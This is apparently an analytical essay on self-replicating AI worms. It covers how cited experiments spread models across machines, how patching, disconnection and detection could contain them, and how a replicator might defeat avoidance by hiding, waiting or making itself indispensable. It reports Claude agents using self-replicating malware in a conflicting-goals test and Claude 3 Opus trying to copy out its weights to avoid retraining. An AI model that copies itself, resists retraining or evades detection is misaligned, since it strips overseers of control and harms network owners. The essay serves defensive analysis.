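Household devices are much more common than data-centre processors, but they are very slow. Zhou and Freeman split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, or roughly 18 words a minute. Guan's worm sent its model hundreds of requests for each target. If that meant 300 answers of 500 tokens each, the 15 boxes would need about four and a half days to attack one machine.

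A smaller model would run faster but make more mistakes. Saxton gave a one-billion-parameter model a list of three household devices it could control, and it reported switching on a garage light that did not exist. But one evening's test of a tiny model is weak evidence about larger ones. In Anthropic's tests, a nine-billion-parameter model got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware.

Some of the researchers' choices also made spreading harder than it might be today. Guan and colleagues used a model from 2025, and two-thirds of its failures to take control of a machine came from faulty code, which newer models write less often. Air and colleagues did not train any model for the task.

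### Patching one weakness or many

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so owners who remove the weaknesses those attacks exploit are safe from it. Guan's worm examined each machine and devised an attack to suit it, and when one approach failed, it tried another.

To see how this affects patching, suppose there are ten common weaknesses, each present on 20% of machines independently of the others. About 89% of machines then have at least one. Suppose also that a worm can use all ten, and that each copy of it makes three more at first.

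| What owners do | Machines with at least one weakness | New copies per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 3 |
| Remove one weakness from every machine | 87% | 2.9 |
| Remove half the instances of all ten | 65% | 2.2 |
| Remove nine-tenths of the instances of all ten | 18% | 0.6 |

Removing one weakness everywhere would stop a worm that relied on it alone, but would barely slow this one. To stop it from growing, owners would have to remove about 83% of the instances of each weakness. In Rescorla's survey, only about two-thirds of administrators fixed a single well-publicised flaw. Real weaknesses probably cluster on neglected machines, which leaves fewer targets overall, but the owners of those machines are the least likely to patch them.

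Broad patching would still have been very effective against Guan's worm, because the worm used publicly known flaws and discovered no new ones. It also relied on mistakes such as reused passwords, which owners have to correct themselves. A network with up-to-date software and careful settings would have given it very few ways in.

Keeping software patched may become harder. Three of the researchers' machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Given public information about these flaws, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. Guan and colleagues believe such a worm could start using a new flaw within hours of its disclosure. Most administrators in Rescorla's survey took longer than a week to patch, if they patched at all. An announcement that prompts careful owners to patch could therefore also help the worm infect machines that are still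 unpatched.

Defenders can use the same AI abilities to search their own machines for weaknesses and check that patches work, which would shorten the delay. Import AI also suggests releasing defensive AI agents onto the Internet to act like white blood cells. Both kinds of protection could continue after infections fall because they don't depend on owners being frightened.

### Disconnecting when there is no off switch

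If a self-copying program relied on a company's online AI service, the company could stop every copy by closing an account. Guan's worm doesn't need one, because its model can run on captured machines. Refusals and usage limits at AI companies would not affect it, and someone would have to deal with the copies one by one.

Disconnecting a machine still protects it and prevents it from infecting others. But a company that cuts its Internet link while keeping its own computers connected to each other may gain little. Guan's worm spread on a network with no direct Internet access, but the researchers provided stored copies of software that the worm needed to download, so a real disconnection might have hindered it more.

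Disconnecting the machines that run the model would help most, since the copies elsewhere cannot plan an attack without it. However, all of these machines would have to be disconnected, because the worm redirects its requests to any that remain. Cleaning machines gradually has a similar drawback, as a surviving copy can reinfect a cleaned machine, which happened with Code Red.

Public sites that distribute open-weight models might be able to stop some self-copying. In a minority of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent downloaded the model from one of these sites, Hugging Face, which could block such downloads if it could tell them apart from ordinary ones. But in most successful runs, the agent sent its own copy directly from one machine to the next.

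Organisations can also divide their networks in advance into sections that cannot freely reach each other. This works like a permanent cut in contacts, so it does not depend on anyone noticing an outbreak. Guan and colleagues expect that even a basic division would greatly limit their worm's reach, but they did not test one.

### Whether owners would notice and refuse

None of these programs relies on someone opening an attachment, so owners cannot avoid them by leaving it unopened, as they could with ILOVEYOU. They have to notice an infection and then remove it. How many would do so depends on how visible the infection is, and the experiments did not measure this because none of them included owners.

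A worm that carries an AI model leaves plenty of traces because it moves very large files, keeps processors busy and searches the network for other machines. The researchers also deliberately gave Guan's worm no means of hiding, and it repeated patterns that monitoring software could learn to recognise. A worm built by criminals would probably hide its activity better. Air and colleagues add that large transfers and busy processors are normal wherever people work with AI, including many places with suitable hardware.

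The owner of a television box would probably see much less, like the office workers who seem to have spread Code Red without knowing it. Few people look at what a television box sends over the Internet, and an owner whose box still plays films has little reason to unplug it, even if infections are widely reported in the news. Internet providers are better placed to notice. If they could recognise the worm, they could warn customers or block its traffic, as a few did during Code Red.

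### Copying speed and human response times

As with a disease, a worm's reproduction number is roughly the number of copies each copy makes per day, multiplied by the number of days before someone removes it. Keeping this number below 1 limits how long owners can take to remove a copy.

| Replicator | Assumed speed while targets are plentiful | Average removal time that would stop growth |
|---|---|---|
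| Code Red | Doubles every 37 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Qwen3.6-27B on easy targets | One attempt an hour, a third of them successful | 3 hours |
| A small model on household devices | Doubles every three days | 4.3 days |

The second row uses 60 minutes per copy, the slower end of the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues report. The third row is one interpretation of Zhou and Freeman's estimate that such a replicator would double in days. Both rows assume that suitable machines are easy to find, so neither is a forecast.

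Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days for comparison with their worm, from a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. Ten days is far too long for the second row and more than twice what the third row allows. If infected household devices doubled every three days, their number would grow tenfold in that time. The Mandiant figure is a rough guide at best, because it covers intrusions in general, including many by people who try to stay hidden. Some organisations also react much faster once they know of an attack, as Maersk did with NotPetya.

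Guan's worm does not fit in the table because the number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, by about three a day, and then slowed. Copies may have been competing for the same few targets. When growth is linear, a defender who takes two days instead of one faces twice as many infections rather than several times as many. But nobody knows whether growth would stay this slow on a network of thousands of machines, and Guan and colleagues expect the worm to speed up as models become more efficient.

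At its measured speed, the worm spreads about as slowly as a disease. It also attacks company networks, which often have staff to look after them, so people could plausibly contain it. If it spread through household devices at the same speed, there would be just as much time to respond, but most of those devices have no administrator to do so.

### Worms that people release

People have written and released every major worm so far, and AI could help more people do this. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) how much damage this might cause. They focused on what they call elite exploits, attacks that spread without anyone clicking on anything, take control of a machine and work against widely used software. They asked respondents to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to each develop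 one by working alone for three months.

Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all data-destroying worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars for the year. In a separate calculation that covered only the first major attack, the increase was about $1–10 billion a year.

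These figures are rough. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, which ran between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model much better at turning flaws into working attacks. The median expert expected AI to give hackers this much help in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. The damage estimates assume that this help is available, so they do not include the chance that it never will be.

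They also describe a danger different from the one posed by Guan's worm. A person could use AI to write an elite exploit and put it in an ordinary worm, which would not need to carry a model or wait for one to reason. It could spread as fast as the worms of the 2000s, leaving people no more time to react than they had then. A single patch would stop it, but only on machines patched beforehand.

The survey therefore also asked about giving trusted defenders access to a new model four months before its public release. The median respondent in each group thought this would reduce the risk, though several respondents doubted that four months would be enough. The Slapper worm gives this doubt some support, since six weeks' warning was not enough for most of the servers in Rescorla's survey.

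### AI systems acting on their own

An AI system might also copy itself without anyone wanting it to. The experiments described so far show little about how likely this is, because they tested whether models could spread when told to, not whether models would try to without being told.

SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a test in which Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a shared program in a different programming language. Their objectives conflicted, and they used self-replicating malware against one another. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

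Both results came from situations that researchers had set up to provoke conflict. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations, even as models' success on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

A leading model trying to escape would face obstacles that someone releasing an open-weight worm would not. It would first have to obtain its own weights, which its developer guards. Nolan reports that some of these models may have more than five trillion parameters. At about one byte per parameter, as in the Qwen file, five trillion would fill 5,000 gigabytes and take 11 hours to send at a gigabit per second. Only a data centre could run the copy, and the centre's operator could shut it down. The model could install a smaller one instead, as Claude did in Air and colleagues' test, but it would then be spreading a different, weaker system.

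## Whether a replicator that anticipates avoidance could defeat it

Anticipation means choosing how to spread based on how hosts will react. A germ can't do this, but whoever writes a worm can, and an AI model carried by the worm might be able to. Neither Guan and colleagues nor Air and colleagues installed active defences against the AI worms in their laboratory experiments, so their results can't show what would happen if a worm anticipated its hosts' reactions.

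### Selection without foresight

Natural selection can produce strains that look as if they had planned ahead. Ants groom infectious spores off one another. In *Pathogen evasion of social immunity*, Stock, Milutinović and colleagues (2023) tested how this grooming affects the fungi that infect the ants. They passed a mixture of six fungal strains through ten successive groups of ants. Some of the exposed ants lived alone, and others had two nestmates to groom them.

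After ten rounds, fungi from the groomed ants provoked half as much grooming as fungi from the solitary ants, produced about twice as many spores, and were less deadly. These differences remained when the researchers compared only the lines in which the same strain had won, so they were not just due to one strain replacing another. The less noticeable spores contained less ergosterol, a substance in fungal membranes. When the researchers sprayed pure ergosterol on healthy ants, their nestmates groomed them more.

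The fungi changed only because grooming had already removed the more noticeable spores. Selection can't adapt a germ to a reaction that its hosts have never shown, or slow the germ's growth this month for a larger gain next year.

Precautions by hosts also do not always make a germ milder. *The Influence Of Social Behavior On Competition Between Virulent Pathogen Strains* (Pharaon and Bauch, 2018) models a mild strain with an R0 of 2 and a deadlier, newer one with an R0 of 1.6. If behaviour never changes, the mild strain always wins. In one example, precautions block up to 70% of the mild strain's transmission but only 40% of the deadlier strain's, because people know less about how the newer strain spreads. Once more than about 53% of people take precautions, the deadlier strain has the higher reproduction number, and in the simulation it invades. In some cases, greater fear of the mild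 strain makes invasion more likely.

Avoidance therefore favours strains that get past the precautions, whether or not they are mild. *Evolution of pathogen virulence* notes that the most transmissible strains often have an intermediate level of virulence. *Social information use shapes the coevolution of sociality and virulence* presents a model in which parasites evolve to be milder as their hosts become more sociable, which suggests that hosts who keep apart could end up with harsher parasites.

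People who write malware (harmful software) can plan for reactions that have not happened yet. *Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics* (Eshghi, Sarkar and Venkatesh, 2015) gives two examples. Regin, discovered in 2014, had been operating since at least 2008. Stuxnet, which attacked the control software of centrifuges, hid on the machines it infected. Its designers worried that it was not spreading enough, so they released a second version that spread faster but was riskier for them. It then escaped its target area and was discovered.

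A worm's author has to settle most of the plan before release. A worm that carries an AI model could revise the plan on each machine, as Guan's worm already did with its attacks. Nobody has shown a worm doing this to avoid alarming the machines' owners.

### The argument

The case for thinking that anticipation would defeat avoidance has four steps.

1. Avoidance restrains a replicator only if hosts notice infections, respond faster than it spreads, can afford to withdraw, and stay careful until it has gone.
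2. A replicator that can predict its hosts' reactions can choose a way of spreading that removes at least one of these conditions.
3. It can do so and still reach about as many hosts, or do about as much harm, as it would have if nobody had reacted.
4. Avoidance would therefore not restrain it.

Step 3 is the weakest. A replicator can stay hidden, spread faster than the response, make itself useful or wait, but each strategy has drawbacks, and some conflict with each other.

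### Staying hidden

Suppose that hosts notice only a fraction v of infections and react to those as before. The feedback formula for the invented town then becomes:

Rt = R0 × S/(1 + avI)

Infections level off when Rt is 1, at a prevalence of:

I* = (R0 × S − 1)/(av)

With the town's R0 of 2.5 and sensitivity (a) of 1,500, if people notice only one infection in ten (v = 0.1), this level rises from 0.1% to 1% while nearly everyone is susceptible. After a year, about a quarter of the town would have caught the disease, instead of about 3.5%.

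| Visibility (v) | I* if everyone is susceptible | Actual peak | Infected in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.9% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 6% | 67% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 17% | 83% |
| 0 | no limit | 23% | 89% |

The second column is inaccurate once many people have been infected, because its formula sets S to 1, as if nobody were immune. The analysis by Alutto and colleagues implies that the result is only an upper limit on the peak. When v is 0.01, about 24% of the town has caught the disease by the time prevalence peaks. Putting the true susceptible share, 76%, into the formula gives the correct peak of 6%, but finding that share requires working through the whole epidemic first. When v is 0.001, the formula predicts that the entire town will be infected at once, although immunity would have made prevalence fall long before that.

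Low visibility gives a replicator more hosts, but it may not let it do more harm. The number of visible infections on the plateau, v × I*, equals (R0 × S − 1)/a for any v. If people notice exactly those infections that make someone ill, about 0.1% of the town is ill at any time, whether that is all of the infected or a tenth of them. A germ that harmed fewer of its hosts would spread further but cause no more illness per day. *Intermediate levels of asymptomatic transmission can lead to the highest epidemic fatalities* (Park, Dushoff and colleagues, 2023) finds that deaths can be highest when asymptomatic transmission is at an intermediate level, which fits this trade-off, since an infection that never causes symptoms would kill nobody.

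### Spreading before symptoms

Some infections are hidden at first and obvious later. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, studied how this affects isolation. Let θ be the share of transmission that comes from people without symptoms, either because they are not ill yet or because they never become ill. If health workers isolate a fraction ε of patients as soon as symptoms appear, the reproduction number falls to:

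R0 × (1 − ε + εθ)

With perfect isolation, ε is 1 and this equals R0 × θ, so isolation alone can stop an outbreak only if θ is below 1/R0. The third column below applies that limit to the researchers' estimates.

| Infection | Transmission without symptoms (θ) | Highest R0 that perfect isolation could control | Estimated R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | Under 11% | At least 9 | 2–4 |
| Smallpox | Under 20% | At least 5 | 4–10 |
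| Pandemic influenza | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | Under 21 |
| HIV in general populations | Over 80% | At most 1.25 | 1–5 |

HIV has no foresight, but it was hard to stop because it spreads for years before it causes illness. COVID-19 fell between SARS and HIV in how much it spread before symptoms. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* cites an estimate that a third to a half of its transmission came before symptoms, and notes that this share changes when control improves. If half of transmission comes before symptoms and isolation prevents three-quarters of the rest, four-fifths of the remaining transmission comes before symptoms.

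Hidden transmission weakens isolation more than avoidance, because isolation requires someone to identify the infected person, while people can avoid everybody without knowing who is infected. In the town, if half of transmission came before symptoms, perfect isolation would leave a reproduction number of 1.25. The other residents would then need to cut the remaining transmission by only 20% to stop the epidemic growing. But they would be reacting to old infections, so spread before symptoms has the same effect as a longer response delay.

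### A model of malware that avoids notice

Eshghi and colleagues modelled the trade-off between spreading and hiding. Their attacker has two variants of the same malware. One keeps copying itself, and the traffic this creates makes it visible. The other stays silent on the machine it has infected. In one version of the model, the defender reduces contact between all machines as the visible variant becomes more common.

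Whatever the exact settings, the attacker does best by switching once. A small group of machines the attacker controls spreads only the visible version until a certain time, then only the silent version. This holds even when the defender reacts to visible infections. In simulations without that reaction, the best plan did 10% better than the best simpler plan tested, so precise foresight helped only modestly.

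Several assumptions favour the attacker. The defender has no patches and can't tell which machines are infected, and nobody ever notices a silent copy. The attacker knows how often machines meet and, because the defender follows a fixed rule, how the defender will respond. Even then, hiding limits the attacker's spread, since a silent copy infects no other machines.

Hiding is also weak because a single discovery can alert everyone. Suppose prevalence in the town has reached 1% because residents notice only one infection in ten, and a new test then reveals the rest. Visibility rises to 1, residents cut transmission by 94%, and prevalence falls by about four-fifths in under four weeks. The same can happen to a worm if a researcher finds one copy and publishes a way to detect all of them.

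But after a discovery is published, owners still have to clean their machines. They may not realise that it applies to them, as with Code Red, and about a third of the servers in Rescorla's survey seemed likely never to be patched. Discovery also comes too late if the replicator has already done what its author wanted.

### Spreading faster than people react

A replicator could also spread too quickly for people to respond in time, as Slammer did. Its speed did not depend on predicting anyone's behaviour, but an author who expects a quick response has more reason to make a replicator fast.

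Rapid copying is hard to hide because it produces a lot of detectable activity. It can also trigger automatic limits on contacts within seconds.

An author who knows about a fixed limit could design a program that stays within it. Unless it already had a list of vulnerable machines, the program would then have to spread slowly, which would give people more time to notice it.

### Waiting until caution lapses

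A replicator could stop spreading until people relax, or put off any harm until it has reached most of its hosts.

Khouzani, Sarkar and Altman, in *Maximum Damage Malware Attack in Mobile Wireless Networks*, modelled malware that decides when to destroy the wireless devices it infects. It has full knowledge of the defences. The most damaging plan is to destroy nothing until a certain time and then destroy devices as fast as possible. (If the defences are set a certain way, that time can be the very beginning.)

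In the model, malware spreads further if it waits before destroying devices, because a destroyed device can't infect others. This doesn't show that malware would wait to avoid frightening people, since owners in the model repair devices at rates that don't depend on how many others have been destroyed. If owners did react to damage, malware would have another reason to wait. In either case, the absence of damage is poor evidence that a network is clean.

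Waiting has disadvantages too, since people replace old machines and install updates for reasons unrelated to the replicator. If 5% of the remaining vulnerable machines disappeared this way each month, about half would be left after 14 months, and a worm that started with an R0 of 2 could no longer spread. Someone might also find the worm while it waits.

An AI worm that can exploit many weaknesses would lose its targets more slowly, since new flaws appear as owners fix old ones. It would still need some copies to survive until people relaxed, and it would have to judge correctly when they had.

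### Software too useful to switch off

Withdrawal is worthwhile only if people lose less by it than they would to the infection. When hospitals turned off email to keep WannaCry out, patients bore some of the disruption. A replicator that ran on equipment nobody dared to turn off would be hard to remove even if everyone knew about it.

In *A Dynamic Game Solution to Malware Attack*, Khouzani, Sarkar and Altman report a similar result for a model of a wireless network that can slow malware by refusing some of its own traffic. If lost service matters enough compared with the damage from malware, the network's best policy may be never to quarantine. This is only indirect support, because the benefit in the model comes from the network's ordinary traffic, not from the malware.

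A replicator that people value for its own sake would be in an even stronger position, but it would have to keep doing useful work, which takes up computing power. Its owners would have a reason to remove it if it obviously acted against them, and they could also look for a program that does the same work without copying itself. However, people who have arranged their work around a program can't always replace it quickly, and the replicator may harm other people instead of its owners.

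### Hosts that anticipate too

So far only the replicator has looked ahead, but in the game that Khouzani and colleagues studied, both sides do. The malware chooses when to destroy devices, the network chooses how much traffic to refuse and how fast to distribute patches, and each expects the other to choose well.

The network's best defence is to start with the strictest quarantine and the fastest patching and drop each at a set time, which caps the damage whatever the malware does. The researchers report a "220% to 270% reduction" in damage compared with the best defence that never changes. Damage can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that it was two to four times as high under the unchanging defence.

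Under the plan, the malware can still exploit the end of the quarantine. In one example, it stops destroying devices at about that time, infects the newly reachable ones, and then starts destroying devices again. The plan still ends the quarantine because keeping it would harm the network more than this loss does.

In the game, a central computer works out the timetable once and broadcasts it, and nobody has to be frightened or even know how many devices are infected. Even when devices' clocks were wrong by up to half the whole period, damage rose by less than 9%. But the timetable starts only when somebody discovers the malware, so this kind of foresight works better against malware that spreads fast or delays its attack than against malware that hides.

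Hosts can reduce concealment by searching for infections instead of waiting for harm. *Detecting Presymptomatic Infection Is Necessary to Forecast Major Epidemics* finds that early forecasts of whether a major epidemic will follow cannot be precise without data on infected people who have no symptoms yet, however carefully doctors record the visible cases. Routine scans can find infections on computers before they cause harm, and the defensive agents that Import AI proposes could scan continuously. In the formula, searching raises v without anyone having to be harmed first.

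### Three imagined replicators

The cases below each take one way of defeating avoidance close to its extreme. The numbers are invented.

Suppose a program doubles every minute and slows down every machine it infects. Starting from one machine, it could reach a million in about 20 minutes. Owners would notice immediately, but those who took an hour to act would be too late. Avoidance during the outbreak would fail just as badly even if the program's author had never thought about how owners would react.

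Only defences already in place can stop this program. If each copy would otherwise make 20 more, owners would have to protect 95% of vulnerable machines beforehand, or automatic limits would have to block 95% of the copying. Once everyone has seen the damage, owners have good reason to clean up and to prepare for the next such program.

**Slow and hidden.** Another program does no visible harm and doubles once a month, so it needs about 20 months to reach a million machines. Suppose the chance that someone recognises it is 1 in 100,000 per infected machine per month. There is then an even chance that someone will have recognised it by the time it reaches about 48,000 machines, or 5% of the million. For an even chance of reaching all million unnoticed, the monthly chance of recognition would have to be about 1 in 2 million per machine.

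If the program doubled every two months instead of every month, it would spend twice as long on other people's machines before reaching the same size. Slowing down would therefore help it only if that cut the monthly chance of recognition by more than half.

If the program kept doubling once a month after discovery, owners could stop its growth by removing copies within about 43 days on average. The danger is a program that hides first and then spreads quickly once someone finds it. From 48,000 machines, it would need fewer than five doublings to reach a million, so people would have almost no time to react. Anticipating avoidance matters most in this case, and owners' best protection is to look for the program early and have automatic limits ready.

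**Useful and welcome.** A third program helps its owners with their work and installs copies on their colleagues' machines. It is worth $20 a month to each of a million owners, but each copy also does $30 of harm a month, spread thinly over everyone. Visibility is 1 and nobody is in a hurry, yet an owner who removes the program loses $20 a month and avoids almost none of the harm. Together, the owners lose $10 million a month by keeping it.

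The program can survive without deceiving anybody, because keeping it is a sensible choice for its owners. The harm is an externality, like the infections that people pass on to strangers. More frightening news would change little unless it showed owners that they would suffer personally. A ban could work, and so could a rival program that did the same job without the harm, since owners would lose nothing by switching.

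A program that anticipated either of these could try to make itself harder to replace. Switching would be easiest in the first few months, before people had come to depend on the program, but it would not yet have done enough harm for many of them to see the need.
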